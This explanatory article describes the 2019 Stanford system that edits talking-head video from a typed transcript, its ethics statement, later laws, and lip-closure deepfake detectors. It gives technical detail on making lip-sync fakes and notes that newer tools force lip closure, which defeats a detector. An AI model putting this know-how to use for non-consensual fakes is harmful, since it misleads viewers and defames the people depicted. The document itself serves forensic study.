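# Maneesh Agrawala on synthetic talking-head video: editing tools, ethics and deepfake detection

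## How the 2019 system makes a filmed speaker say new words

Maneesh Agrawala is a computer scientist at Stanford University who works on computer graphics, visualization and tools for audio and video. According to his faculty profile (*Maneesh Agrawala*, Stanford University), he holds a chair in computer science, directs the Brown Institute for Media Innovation and worked at Berkeley from 2005 to 2015. He is the senior author of *Text-based Editing of Talking-head Video* (Fried, Tewari and colleagues, 2019). It describes a system that alters talking-head video, which shows a speaker's face and upper body, so that the person appears to say words an editor has typed into a transcript. In 2020 Agrawala co-wrote a paper on a method for detecting such edits, and he has since argued publicly that detection will not work in the long run.

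A deepfake is audio or video that someone has made or altered with machine learning to show something that did not happen, usually to deceive. *Protecting World Leaders Against Deep Fakes* (Agarwal, Farid and colleagues, 2019) sorts deepfakes into three kinds. A face-swap replaces the face in the video with another person's. In a puppet-master deepfake, a performer acts in front of a camera, and the target's head, eyes and expression move to match. A lip-sync deepfake changes only the mouth region, to fit new speech. The 2019 system makes lip-sync video, but it can change a single word and leave the rest of the recording alone. One word can change what a statement means, which is why *Detecting Deep-Fake Videos from Phoneme-Viseme Mismatches* (Agarwal, Farid and colleagues, 2020) singles out word-by-word editing as especially hard to detect.

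Making and detecting such video both depend on the link between phonemes, the units of sound that distinguish one word from another, and visemes, the visible mouth shapes that go with them. Several phonemes can share a viseme. For example, M, B and P all require the lips to close completely, so a lip-reader cannot tell "mama" from "papa" by the mouth alone.

Agrawala had worked for years on transcript-based editing, in which an editor changes a video by changing its transcript. *Tools for placing cuts and transitions in interview video* (Berthouzoz, Li and Agrawala, 2012) linked a transcript to the raw footage, so that deleting text cut the matching video. The tool could cut and move words but not create them, and it hid a cut cleanly only where the speaker was sitting still. Other systems could create new speech but needed more than text. Synthesizing Obama, from 2017, fitted new lip movements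 to an audio recording, but it needed 14 hours of video of Obama, and the recording had to be in his voice or an impersonator's. Face2Face and similar systems needed a performer to act out the new speech on camera. According to Stanford News' *Stanford engineers make editing video as easy as editing text*, Ohad Fried began work on the 2019 system as a graduate student at Princeton and continued it in Agrawala's lab. He wanted a system that needed only typing.

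### Preparing the footage

The system works in five stages. The first two run once for each video, and the other three run again for every edit.

The first stage is phoneme alignment. An existing program, P2FA, uses the transcript and soundtrack to identify each phoneme the speaker pronounces and when it starts and ends. Aligning an hour of speech takes about 20 minutes. If there is no transcript, speech-recognition software can produce one. One of the four test videos, a 90-minute YouTube interview, had an automatic transcript with errors, and Fried and colleagues still got good results from it.

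In stage two the system fits a 3D head model to every frame. The model uses 257 numbers: 80 for the shape of the face, 80 for its colour, 64 for the expression, 27 for the lighting, and six for the head's position and direction. The later stages depend on this separation because it lets the system combine the expression from one frame with the head position from another, which isn't possible with raw pixels. Fitting takes 110 milliseconds a frame, or more than six hours for an hour of video at 60 frames a second.

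### Searching for mouth shapes

In an example from Fried and colleagues, an editor changes "spider" to "fox", a word the actress never says in the recording. The system first turns the new word into phonemes, roughly F, AA, K and S. Text carries no timing, so a speech synthesizer pronounces the word and the system measures how long each phoneme lasts. Then it searches the footage for stretches of speech that should look like the new word.

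In the example, the system combines parts of "viper" and "ox" to make "fox". "Ox" supplies the last three phonemes exactly. The V in "viper" stands in for the F, because a speaker makes both sounds with the lower lip against the upper teeth. The system uses a table that sorts English phonemes into 17 groups, including one for silence. F and V share a group, as do M, B and P.

To compare candidates, the search gives each pairing of a phoneme *v* in the footage with a phoneme *w* in the new text a cost:

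$$C_{\text{swap}}(v,w) = C_{\text{vis}}(v,w)\,\big(|v|+|w|\big) + 10^{-4}\,\big|\,|v|-|w|\,\big|$$

The bars around a phoneme stand for its duration. The weight $C_{\text{vis}}$ is 0 if the two phonemes are the same, 0.5 if they differ but share a viseme, and 1 if their visemes differ. Multiplying this weight by the summed durations penalizes long mismatches more heavily, on the reasoning that viewers are more likely to notice them. The second term adds a very small penalty for a difference in duration.

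In an example with invented durations, the new text requires a P lasting 0.08 seconds, and each candidate in the footage lasts 0.10 seconds.

| Candidate in the footage | Weight | Mismatch term | Length term | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P (same phoneme) | 0 | 0 | 0.000002 | 0.000002 |
| B (same viseme) | 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.000002 | 0.090002 |
| S (different viseme) | 1 | 0.18 | 0.000002 | 0.180002 |

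As a match for a P, another P carries almost no penalty, and an S carries twice the penalty of a B. The scale is crude. A B looks just like a P, while an S leaves the lips open when they have to be shut, and a factor of two hardly captures that difference. The formula also gives all pairs of different visemes the same weight, so it doesn't separate bad mismatches from mild ones. The search may skip or add a phoneme, at a penalty of 1 each time. With durations in seconds, that is more than five times the penalty for the S, so it happens only as a last resort.

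By the same formula, any F in the footage would have been a better match than the V in "viper". An hour of speech contains plenty of Fs, so the fox example illustrates the principle but is unlikely to occur in practice.

Longer insertions need more pieces. To replace "napalm" with "french toast" in the sentence "I like the smell of napalm in the morning", the system took the opening sounds from "fresh", the middle from "drenched" and the end from "roast". Every join between pieces risks a visible flaw, so for each piece the search adds a penalty of 0.001 divided by the number of phonemes in that piece. A four-phoneme word adds 0.00025 if found whole, about 0.0013 if split into one phoneme and three, like "fox", and 0.004 if split into four single phonemes. These penalties are tiny compared with the 0.09 for matching a P to a B, so in practice they decide between splits that match about equally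 well, and will rarely make the search accept a wrong mouth shape to avoid a join.

The system tries every way of splitting the new text, finds the best match for each piece, and keeps the split with the lowest total score. This search is practical because edits are short and the program stores the result for any piece that appears in more than one split.

Fried and colleagues tested whether the search could look for whole phrases using TIMIT, a collection of 2,388 sentences that speech researchers designed to be rich in different sounds. They drew sequences from it and looked for the same sequences elsewhere in the collection. Exact matches longer than about four to six visemes were rare. Even a word of ordinary length may be too long to match exactly, so the next stage has to join shorter pieces well.

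### Joining the pieces and drawing the face

The snippets cannot go straight into the video because they come from different minutes of the recording, so the head is in a different place in each, and their phonemes last slightly too long or too short. Stage four therefore works on the head model's parameters rather than the pixels. It stretches or squeezes each snippet until every phoneme lasts as long as the new speech requires. For the background, it takes about a sentence's worth of the original video around the edit and repeats or drops frames to match the new length.

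The system then assembles one set of numbers per frame, using a different rule for each group of numbers. Face shape and colour stay fixed, since the person is the same throughout. Lighting shifts gradually from its value just before the edit to its value just after. Head position comes from the background clip, so that the new face sits where the head actually is. Only the expression comes from the snippets, because the expression numbers encode the mouth shapes. At each join the system blends the expressions over 67 milliseconds, about four frames at 60 frames a second. Fried and colleagues found this short enough to keep individual visemes and long enough to hide the join. Without blending, the mouth in one test snapped shut between one frame and the next.

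Stage five is neural rendering, which uses a trained network to turn a rough computer-graphics image into a photorealistic one. In each background frame, the system blanks out the lower face and part of the neck, then draws the 3D model's lower face in the gap with the new expression. This composite looks crude because the skin does not quite match and the mouth has no inside. The network turns it into a convincing frame and generates the missing teeth.

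The network's training data come from the footage itself. For any original frame, the system can paste the 3D model's lower face over the real one, using the speaker's actual expression in that frame. This produces a crude composite, and the original frame serves as the correct output for it. Repeating this across the whole video gives the network a large set of examples of one person's mouth. Because the examples are specific to that video, each new video needs a new network.

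The main network is trained to reduce three measures of error. The first compares its pixels with the true frame and counts errors around the mouth ten times as heavily as errors elsewhere. The other two come from a pair of auxiliary networks, trained at the same time to distinguish real footage from generated footage. One examines single frames, and the other examines the changes between successive frames, where flicker shows up. The main network learns to produce footage that both classify as real. It also takes the two preceding frames as input along with the current one, so that the mouth moves smoothly.

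The network also receives the rest of the frame, so the edit preserves moving hands and busy backgrounds. The renderer builds on Deep Video Portraits, a 2018 method that used only the head's motion and failed when anything else moved. In a comparison with simplified versions, both the background input and the extra weight on the mouth made the teeth visibly sharper.

These steps produce silent video. To add sound, an editor can use a speech synthesizer, use VoCo, a 2017 program that assembles new words from snippets of recorded speech, or have the performer record the new line. Fried and colleagues had the performer record the line for most of the results they present in a performer's own voice. Someone without the performer's cooperation would still have needed another source for a convincing voice.

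### Time, footage and failures

The system was slow. Training the network took 42 hours for each video. A search through an hour of footage then took between 10 minutes and 2 hours for each insertion, so an editor could not try out several wordings and pick the best. (A faster tool followed in 2020.)

It also needed at least 40 minutes of footage, according to Stanford News, and about an hour for the best results, mainly for the search. When Fried and colleagues trained the renderer on 5% of their hardest video, its average error rose only from 0.018 to 0.021, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. But with less footage, the search finds fewer good matches. Deleting a word needs no new mouth shapes, so it can work on shorter recordings. For insertions, the visemes in the new phrase mattered more than its length.

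Some failures are unrelated to time or data. The search does not account for mood, so it can join a piece of a happy word to a piece of a sad one, and the resulting face looks uncanny. A hand passing in front of the mouth spoils the rendering, because the system has no model of hands. Stretching the background can put blinks and gestures out of sync with the speech. In the replicability review *Text-based editing of talking-head video*, Digne found no source code from the team, so outsiders have had little chance to look for further problems.

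### Did viewers believe it?

To test how real the edits looked, Fried and colleagues filmed two people each speaking six sentences, then the same sentences with one or more words changed. They used the system to edit each original clip to match the changed sentence. This gave them 36 clips: 12 originals, 12 genuine recordings of the changed sentences, and 12 edits. In an online study, 138 participants watched clips one at a time, in random order, and rated their agreement with the statement "This video clip looks real to me" from 1 to 5. The researchers collected 2,993 responses and counted a rating of 4 or 5 as "real".

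| Clips | Rated real | Rated not real (1 or 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine, original sentence | 80.6% | 10.5% |
| Genuine, changed sentence | 82.2% | 8.6% |
| Edited by the system | 59.6% | 30.4% |

Participants knew that the study was about video editing, and they were wary even of genuine clips, accepting only about 81% as real. Compared with that figure, the 59.6% rate for edited clips means that the edits passed roughly three-quarters as often as real footage did. Some of the doubt about the edited clips came from this general wariness rather than from visible flaws. Someone who saw such a clip without warning would probably accept it more often than these participants did, but the study had no unwarned group, so the size of the difference is unknown.

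Viewers rejected the edits about three times as often as the genuine clips, a gap far too large to be chance. Fried and colleagues accept that their results are not on par with real video. They also write that more than half of the participants found the edits convincing, but their 59.6% figure is a share of responses, not participants, and comes from 12 edited clips of two people. The soundtracks probably also helped the edits pass as real, if these clips used the performer's real voice, as the paper's clips usually do. The study supports the conclusion that in 2019 a short edit of a cooperative speaker who had been filmed for an hour could fool a wary viewer more often than not.

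### Text-driven editing since then

Changing a recorded speaker's words by typing is now an ordinary software feature. The commercial editing program Descript calls it Regenerate. According to Descript's *Regenerate Overview*, a user edits the script and clicks a button, and the program makes new audio and video together by default. It works only in English, requires an authorized AI copy of the speaker's voice to change the words, and asks for consent the first time a user regenerates video. Pritchard (2025), writing for the company in *How Descript Built Video Regenerate & Translation*, says the tool has reached thousands of users and works on a new speaker immediately, with no training on that person. Researchers have also stopped training a separate network for each speaker. Flynn, Paier and colleagues (2026), in *EditYourself*, adapted a general video-generation model to add, remove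 or retime speech. It renders ten seconds of high-definition video in 225 seconds on a single graphics processor. Kim, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *FacEDiT*, trained their model on about 200 hours of ordinary video by hiding stretches of facial motion and having it fill them in from the speech and the surrounding movement. They consider it reliable for edits of up to about 30 seconds, whereas the 2019 system's main demonstrations changed a word or a phrase. Some old problems remain. Kim and colleagues report failures when something covers much of the face, and Pritchard concedes that beards can come out slightly degraded and that a car that has left the frame may reappear.

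## The 2019 ethics statement and the safeguards it asks for

Fried and colleagues put a four-paragraph ethics statement before the technical sections of their 2019 paper. They say they developed the system for storytelling. Film editors often have to re-time or reword dialogue after a small script change, which at the time meant tedious manual work. Fried and colleagues also expected the system to help people adapt videos to different audiences, for example by rewording an instruction video for viewers from different backgrounds or a story for children of a different age.

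Agrawala and his co-authors fear that someone will use synthetic talking-head video to falsify personal statements and slander prominent people. They point out that image and video manipulation is as old as the media themselves, but they see a greater risk with footage of a person speaking, because audiences sometimes treat it as authoritative evidence of what that person thinks and intends.

The focus on prominent people made sense in 2019, when the system needed about an hour of footage and few private individuals had that much of themselves online. It soon became too narrow. *Iterative Text-based Editing of Talking-heads Using Neural Retargeting* (Yao, Fried and colleagues, 2020), which Agrawala also co-authored, described a successor that usually needs only two to three minutes of the speaker, and plenty of people who are not famous have posted that much video of themselves talking. The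 newer system borrows mouth movements from another actor, whom the team filmed for an hour, and adapts them to the speaker's face. A six-word edit takes about 40 seconds. Viewers rated its short edits real 64.9% of the time, compared with 55.6% for the 2019 method with more than an hour of footage. For whole sentences, the figures were 56.2% and 37.1%.

### Who has to act

Fried and colleagues call it critical that video made with their tool be clearly presented as synthetic. They accept context that tells viewers they are watching fiction, a direct statement in the video, or a watermark, which is a signal embedded in the video that identifies it as synthetic or edited. The context is lost when someone cuts a clip out of a film and posts it alone, and anyone can trim off an opening notice. A watermark in the picture itself stays with the clip unless somebody removes it.

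They also consider it essential to get the performers' permission for any alteration before sharing the result with a broad audience. This leaves out fakes sent to a single employer or relative, which can also do a lot of damage. Agrawala later stated the rule with no exception for small audiences. He said in Analytics India Magazine's *Stanford University Professor Maneesh Agrawala On Video Editing Tools, Deep Fakes* that users must make the audience aware of the manipulation and that the actor's consent is "a must".

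Fried and colleagues address their remaining requests to people other than the user. They want researchers to keep working on forensics (examining a video for traces of tampering), fingerprinting (computing a short code from a video's content so that software can recognize the video later) and verification (checking a video against a trusted record). They also want a public debate that leads to laws balancing the risks of misuse against creative, consensual uses.

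| Safeguard | Who has to act | Does the 2019 system enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure by context or direct statement | User | No |
| Disclosure by watermark | User, or the toolmaker by building it in | No: the method includes no watermark |
| Performers' permission | User | No: the method includes no consent check |
| Forensics, fingerprinting, verification | Researchers | Outside the system |
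| Regulations and laws | Legislators, after public debate | Outside the system |

The system runs on whatever footage the user supplies, whether or not the speaker has consented. One of the test videos is a YouTube interview, and the paper does not mention whether the speaker agreed to any edits, though they may well have.

The two safeguards that apply to an individual video, disclosure and consent, both depend on the person making it, and someone who wants to slander a politician has no reason to label the video or ask permission. In a paper from the same group a year later, Yao and colleagues repeat both rules but concede that these guidelines alone will not stop bad actors. They also ask legislators for laws that penalize misuse, a firmer request than the one in the 2019 paper. Fried and Agrawala acted on their own request for forensics work by co-writing the 2020 detector.

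### Publishing the method, withholding the code

Agrawala told Analytics India Magazine that the group had chosen not to release its code because of the potential harm, a safeguard it could apply itself. That is why Digne found no source code. He said the group was open to sharing the tools with researchers who asked, under limits he did not specify. The interview is undated, but it probably comes from 2020 or later because he describes the detector in it.

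This caution is in some tension with the argument for publishing. Fried and colleagues hope that the technical details will spread awareness of how such systems work and prompt research into forgery detection, watermarking and verification. Yao and colleagues make the same case for their own tool. But the 2019 paper contains the table of mouth shapes, the search formula with its constants and the training objective for the renderer, and its supplement adds the full network architecture, which is enough for a competent graphics group to rebuild the system. Withholding the code kept out everyone without the skill or the months to do that, probably including most people who wanted to misuse it.

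Withholding the code also made it harder for forensic researchers to test detectors. They could learn where to look from the published method, but they needed a supply of actual fakes for testing. Without the code, an outside team had to ask the group for help or rebuild the system itself. Sharing on request seems a reasonable compromise, although it leaves the inventors to decide who counts as a legitimate researcher.

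Better tools can also erase the evidence that detectors use, whatever their makers intend. The 2020 editing tool can force the mouth shut on M, B and P, the closures that the detector checks. Yao and colleagues added this feature to fix a visible flaw in the video.

By 2026, withholding the code did little to prevent misuse, because Descript, Flynn and colleagues, and others had built comparable editors. Agrawala's group could slow misuse of its own system but couldn't control how people used the others. The decision still looks right for 2019, when other editors were worse and few people could have built a comparable one.

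### Fried's defence and two outside views

In June 2019 Fried defended the system to Stanford News. He said that such technologies will always attract bad actors, but that "the struggle is worth it" for the creative uses. He compared the system to photo-editing software, which raised similar concerns before people decided they wanted to live in a world with it. He also noted that there were already many easier ways to manipulate video.

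He had a point that there are easier ways to fake a video. In 2020 Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centered AI, described a Republican video that doctored an interview with Joe Biden using a cruder technique than lip-sync editing. A forger who can get the effect with an ordinary cut doesn't need to train a network. But this argument couldn't hold for long, because it depended on the new method staying harder than the old ones. The comparison with photo editing is also less comforting than it sounds, since people arguably got used to edited photographs by trusting photographs less.

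Fried's proposed remedies included better forensics and an opt-in watermark that would identify edited content and come with a full ledger of the edits. He said these would not fix everything, so viewers had to stay sceptical, and raising public awareness was perhaps the most pressing task. An opt-in watermark is a weaker demand than the paper's disclosure requirement, which applies to every video made with the tool. It would suit an honest editor who wants to show a broadcaster exactly what changed, but a forger would leave it off.

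Even a compulsory watermark can be erased. The journalist Brit Dawson raised this problem in *The terrifying deepfake tool that lets you put words in people's mouths* (2019) with Haerin Shin, who co-taught a course on the ethics of AI at Vanderbilt University. Shin said that people who want to misuse the software and know how to erase a watermark will erase it, but that the watermark will still stop a larger part of the population. She thought that such technologies were bound to emerge, and that the useful question was how to build equally effective measures against misuse.

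Her reply is sound as long as erasing a watermark takes skill. If one skilled person writes a program that lets anyone remove it, most of the deterrent is gone. Her reply also depends on the toolmaker adding the watermark, and a forger can avoid it by using a rebuilt tool or one that doesn't add watermarks.

Shin also warned of "an illusion of ease" around such tools, meaning that a simple interface hides how hard the software is to operate. Dawson concluded that an ordinary person with a MacBook was unlikely to get the system working. That was a fair assessment of a research prototype with no public code, but it isn't true of today's commercial editors.

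Dawson's other expert, Cansu Canca, the founder and director of AI Ethics Lab, was more worried about the audience. She argued that people base decisions on what they know, so a deepfake corrupts a decision at an early stage, with effects on democratic systems and public health. Performers' permission doesn't prevent this harm. A politician might agree to an edit that removes an embarrassing answer from an interview, and then only disclosure would protect the voters who watch it.

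### Content Credentials

Content Credentials are the closest existing equivalent to Fried's ledger of edits. They are a form of provenance, a record attached to a file of where it came from and how it was edited. Shruti Agarwal, the first author of the 2020 detector paper, now works at Adobe and is helping to develop them. In Adobe Research's *Restoring Trust and Empowering Artists with Content Credentials* (2025), she compares them to nutrition labels. A viewer clicks an icon on an image to learn how it was made and edited. Agarwal wants people to be able to distinguish a wholly AI-generated image from a photograph in which AI removed a small speck, a difference that a label saying only "made with AI" would hide.

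This differs from her doctoral research, in which she searched the pixels or motion of a file of unknown origin for signs of tampering. With Content Credentials, the creator supplies the evidence and the viewer decides how to interpret it.

The credentials can be lost because they are metadata, information stored alongside the image, which many websites and platforms strip from files. Agarwal said in March 2025 that she had spent two years on this problem. Her solution adds an invisible watermark to the image's pixels, where it remains if a platform strips the metadata. Software can detect the watermark without searching a database, then use it to find the missing record. The project also uses fingerprinting. She has also demonstrated a version that keeps the credentials available for images printed on physical objects.

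Her examples are still images, whereas the watermark in an edited interview would have to survive cutting and recompression. The method also deals mainly with accidental loss. An honest creator's record has a good chance of surviving a careless platform, but a forger can leave out the record or, as Shin said of watermarks in general, try to erase it.

A missing credential is therefore weak evidence of anything, and will remain so until most honest material carries one. Agarwal names adoption as one of the most important tasks for now. The Content Authenticity Initiative, which Adobe founded in 2019, the year of the editing paper, promotes adoption and had more than 4,000 members from civil society, media and technology by March 2025.

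### Labelling and consent in law

The European Union has since turned part of the 2019 request for disclosure into a legal duty. SCL's *European Commission publishes first draft of Code of Practice* (2025) explains that Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative systems to mark AI-generated or manipulated content in a machine-readable form. Professional users of these systems must clearly label deepfakes.

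The labelling rule took effect on 2 August 2026, as Euronews' *AI-generated label becomes mandatory in the EU* (2026) reported. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) describes a voluntary code of practical steps, published on 10 June, to help companies meet their mandatory duties.

The start date for the machine-readable marks is less clear. The Commission's June announcement gave 2 August as the start date for the Act's transparency obligations in general. Later that month, Parliament voted to amend the Act and postpone some of its obligations, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). A news brief, BriefTea's *EU forces AI firms to label synthetic content from today*, gives 2 December 2026 as the start date for the marking duties. The later date may reflect the postponement, and both dates have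 now passed.

Making toolmakers responsible for the mark improves on the 2019 arrangement, which depended entirely on users' good faith. But the labelling duty leaves a large gap because it covers only professional use. It does not apply to a private person who fakes a video to humiliate a neighbour. The provider's hidden mark may still be in the file if that person used a compliant tool and did not remove the mark.

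The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine prohibited practices. The newest, which takes effect in December 2026, bans AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate content or child sexual abuse material, including "nudification" apps. This is stricter on consent than the 2019 statement because it applies to the tool that makes the content, even if no one shares the result widely. But it is also much narrower, because it covers only sexual material. It doesn't cover a video that makes a politician appear to announce a resignation. The rule that plainly applies to such a video is the labelling rule.

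In the United States, the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law in May 2025, similarly makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of a person without consent, including images made with AI. It also gave online platforms a year to set up a process for removing such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Neither this law nor the European ban requires a speaker's consent before someone changes the words in an ordinary interview, the kind of edit Fried and colleagues built their system to make. A victim of a false quotation would have to rely on other law, such as defamation.

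## Detecting fakes from lips that fail to close

Fried and Agrawala wrote the 2020 detector paper with two forensics researchers at Berkeley, Shruti Agarwal and Hany Farid. Agarwal and Farid already had a way to protect well-known politicians by modelling how each one moves while talking and flagging video that didn't fit the model. That approach works poorly on lip-sync deepfakes, as Agarwal explains in her doctoral dissertation, *Detecting Synthetic Faces by Understanding Real Faces* (2021). Most of the face still belongs to the real speaker, and a changed word is too short to reveal anyone's habits. Detectors that look for odd pixels also do poorly, because the altered area is small and ordinary recompression can erase the traces.

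Agarwal and colleagues therefore looked for mouth shapes that don't match the sounds being spoken. Emphasis and volume change most mouth shapes, but everyone except ventriloquists closes their lips to say M, B and P, however they say them. If the soundtrack has a P and the lips stay apart, something is wrong with the video.

### Finding the sounds and checking the lips

Google's speech recognition first transcribes the soundtrack, and a person corrects the errors. P2FA, the alignment program from the 2019 editing system, then times each phoneme. The method checks only the M, B and P sounds. The lips have to shut before these sounds come out, so it examines six frames, a fifth of a second, around the start of each one. If the lips close completely in any of the six, the sound passes. Using several frames allows for small timing errors.

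Agarwal and colleagues tried three ways of deciding whether the lips had closed. In the manual test, an analyst compared the six frames with a reference frame from the same video in which the mouth was clearly shut, and labeled the sequence open or closed. These labels also served as the correct answers for judging the two automatic tests.

The first automatic test measures brightness along a vertical line down the middle of the mouth. On closed lips the line is mostly an even skin tone. On an open mouth it jumps from skin to bright teeth, to the dark back of the mouth, to teeth and back to skin. The program adds up the sizes of the dips, *l*, and of the peaks, *h*, in each frame *i*, and compares them with the reference frame *r*:

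$$d = \min_{i=1,\dots,6} \big(|l_i - l_r| + |h_i - h_r|\big)$$

A small *d* means at least one frame looks like the closed mouth. The test needs no training data, but it can fail when the lips take a different shape from the reference or open on only one side.

The second automatic test is a neural network that labels the mouth in a single frame as open or closed. Agarwal and colleagues trained it on 15,600 hand-labelled frames, all of Barack Obama.

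Re-encoding a video can put its audio out of sync with the picture, which would make a real video look fake, so the method first realigns the two. It shifts the audio by up to a second in either direction, in steps of a tenth of a second, and keeps the shift that matches the most M, B and P sounds to closed lips. On four fakes from Instagram and YouTube, this raised the share of correct closures from 45.5% to 90.9%. However, it also gives a fake its best possible alignment, and in a clip with only two or three such sounds, a shift that matches them by chance may be easy to find.

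### What the lips did in real and fake video

The test material included audio-driven fakes of Obama, made with the Synthesizing Obama method, and two sets of fakes from the 2019 text-based system, one of short edits and one of longer edits. The short edits came from the 2019 paper. For the longer ones, the team extended the system to change more of what the speaker says. The analyst found the closure rates below after alignment.

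| Footage | Clips | Average length | M, B and P sounds | Lips closed | Mismatches per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real video | 79 | 28 s | 1,582 | 99.7% | 0.001 |
| Audio-driven fakes | 111 | 32 s | 2,323 | 76.8% | 0.15 |
| Short text edits | 24 | 6.5 s | 57 | 70.2% | 0.11 |
| Longer text edits | 59 | 5.2 s | 166 | 18.7% | 0.43 |
| Fakes found online | 4 | 22 s | 66 | 90.9% | 0.05 |

Real speakers almost never missed a lip closure, and Agarwal and colleagues attributed the few exceptions to labelling or transcription errors. This is the strongest result in the paper because it makes even one clear mismatch suspicious.

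There is a large gap between the two kinds of text edit, even though the same system made both. The most likely explanation is that a short edit changes only a word or two, and the rest of the clip is real footage in which the lips close properly. The fakes found online came closest to real speech, but four clips are too few to say much about fakes in general.

To judge a whole video, the method flags it if the share of mismatches exceeds the 0.3% found in real footage. Thirty seconds of real speech contains about 21 M, B and P sounds, and 0.3% of 21 is far less than one. In practice, then, a single mismatch condemns the clip. Agarwal and colleagues report these results for 30 seconds of video:

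| Test | Real video correctly passed | Audio-driven fakes caught | Short text edits caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | 96.0% | 97.8% | 97.4% |
| Brightness profile | 93.4% | 97.0% | 92.8% |
| Neural network | 93.4% | 97.8% | 81.0% |

The network did as well as the analyst on Obama but much worse on the strangers in the text edits. The simple brightness test did better on new faces. More varied training data would probably help the network, as the paper suggests. Stanford HAI's *Using AI to Detect Seemingly Perfect Deep-Fake Videos* (2020) says that more than 80% of fakes are detected, which matches the network's weakest figure here, but doesn't mention that this figure assumes a 30-second video.

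Both automatic tests were set to mistake a closed mouth for an open one only 0.5% of the time, but the chance of an error grows with the number of sounds checked, and the tests wrongly flag 6.6% of real 30-second videos. If a platform checked 1,000 such clips, ten of them fake, it would flag about 65 real clips and at most ten fakes. That may be tolerable if an analyst reviews every flagged clip, but it rules out automatic removal.

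Poor image quality makes detection harder. After heavy recompression, the brightness test classified 90.5% of mouths correctly and the network 88.3%. After the team shrank the video to half size and enlarged it again, the brightness test was right 83.8% of the time and the network 89.9%. Blurring flattens the peaks and dips in the brightness profile, so the test classifies open mouths as closed and misses fakes. An analyst can often still see the small gap between the lips.

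### Why a one-word edit is hardest to catch

If mismatches turn up independently at a rate of *r* per second, the chance of seeing at least one in *t* seconds is

$$P(t) = 1 - e^{-rt}$$

For the short text edits, *r* is 0.11, so the chance is about 10% in one second and 96% in 30 seconds. For the fakes found online, *r* is 0.05, and the chance is about 78% in 30 seconds.

The 24 short-edit clips, however, average 6.5 seconds and total 156 seconds. Neither the paper nor Agarwal's dissertation, which repeats the figures, explains how the team got a 30-second detection rate from them. The analyst's 97.4% is close to the 96% from the formula, so the team may have pooled the clips or extrapolated from the mismatch rates.

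The analyst could have caught at most 71% of the actual clips, because the 57 sounds included only 17 mismatches and at least seven of the 24 clips therefore had none. The 97.4% cannot be the share of clips caught. The formula gives 51% at 6.5 seconds, so roughly half is a fairer estimate of how often the method, as it stands, would catch one of these short edits.

A longer video helps only if the fake speech continues. When a forger changes one word in a 30-second answer, the other 29 seconds or so are genuine, and they add chances for a false alarm without adding evidence of the edit. The method can catch the edit only if the new word contains an M, B or P sound. "Fox" and "french toast", the insertions that Fried and colleagues used as examples, contain none. Cutting the word "not" out of a sentence can reverse its meaning without creating any new M, B or P sound.

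Agarwal and colleagues propose checking every viseme, which would let the detector test many more words. This is harder because most mouth shapes vary with the neighbouring sounds, so the detector would have to account for how much variation is normal. They also expect later fakes to match sounds and mouth shapes more carefully, and describe their method as one tool among several.

### An editing tool that closes the lips

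In November 2020, Yao and colleagues published the next editing tool from Agrawala's group, a faster successor to the 2019 system. Each edit takes 40 seconds, but only after a day's preparation for each new speaker, including 17 hours to train the renderer. Much of the speed comes from a simpler search. The tool no longer skips or adds phonemes, looks for pieces of at most six phonemes, and uses an index of mouth-shape pairs to find candidates without scanning the whole recording.

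Yao and colleagues noticed that the mouth sometimes failed to shut on M, B and P. They attribute this to errors in tracking the face, small timing errors and the blending between snippets, which can average a closed mouth with an open one. Their tool now inserts two closed-mouth frames at the start of every M, B and P, and users can lengthen or shorten the closure if the result looks wrong. They cite the detector paper to support the point that closure matters to realism.

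The repair could help fakes pass the detector, since one closed frame in six is enough, but Yao and colleagues do not report running the detector on their videos. The tool inserts the closed frames before it adapts the movements to the new speaker's face and renders them, and either step could part the lips again. The detector may well do worse on the new tool's output, but the paper doesn't show how much worse.

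### Lip-sync detectors in 2025 and 2026

Newer detectors use more than lip closure. *PIA* (Datta, Ranga and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea from three phonemes to 14, including F, V, W and several vowels. Its network takes images of the mouth, measurements of how wide and high the lips open, and a numerical description of the speaker's identity, which tends to jump between frames in a face-swap. On DeepSpeak v2.0, a set of recent fakes, it scored an AUC of 99.24% for lip-sync deepfakes. AUC is the chance that a detector rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random real video, so guessing scores 50%.

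Most of that performance comes from the mouth pictures. A version without them scored only 68%, while a version without the lip measurements, the input closest to the 2020 cue, still scored 98%. The network has evidently learned to detect something in the pixels besides whether the lips meet. As a result, the system needs further training to work reliably at new video resolutions.

A second system from the same laboratory does not use sound. In *LoCC*, Datta, Jia and Lyu (2026) trained a model on real mouths to predict each frame from the ones before and after it. The prediction is close to the actual frame in real video, but less so in a lip-sync fake. Because the system compares frame by frame, it could in principle find a single altered word, whatever its phonemes.

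So far, LoCC locates faked passages only roughly. On LAV-DF, where only part of each video is fake, it reached an average precision of 91% when a predicted passage had to overlap the true one by at least half. On the larger AV-Deepfake1M, its average precision was 41%, falling to 18% when the required overlap rose to three-quarters. In classifying whole videos as real or fake, it had an AUC of 0.99 on FakeAVCeleb, a standard test set, and 0.98 on KoDF, a Korean set it had not trained on.

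The near-perfect scores on FakeAVCeleb deserve some suspicion. In *DeepFake Doctor*, Klemt, Segna and Rohrbach (2025) showed that the dataset's clips with fake audio begin with a short silence that the real clips lack. When they trimmed the silence, the AUC of one version of their detector fell from 99.98% to about 54% on clips with real pictures and fake sound. PIA discards silent frames and LoCC uses only pictures, so the silence probably doesn't explain their results.

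In the usual test of unfamiliar fakes on FakeAVCeleb, which PIA also uses, a detector can train on videos from the lip-sync program Wav2Lip and then be tested on "new" videos from the same program with different audio. Klemt and colleagues point out that KoDF also contains Wav2Lip fakes. LoCC's result on this Korean dataset is good evidence that it works on new speakers and a new language, but weaker evidence that it works on a new generator.

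A new generator can cause a much bigger drop. *Lip-Focused Audio-Visual Consistency Detects Speech Content Manipulation beyond Coarse Synchronization* (2026) describes a detector that classified 278 of 280 FakeAVCeleb samples correctly. It detected 519 of 627 fakes (83%) from Video-Retalking, a program absent from its training. SyncNet, an older program that measures whether lips and sound are in sync, detected 80%.

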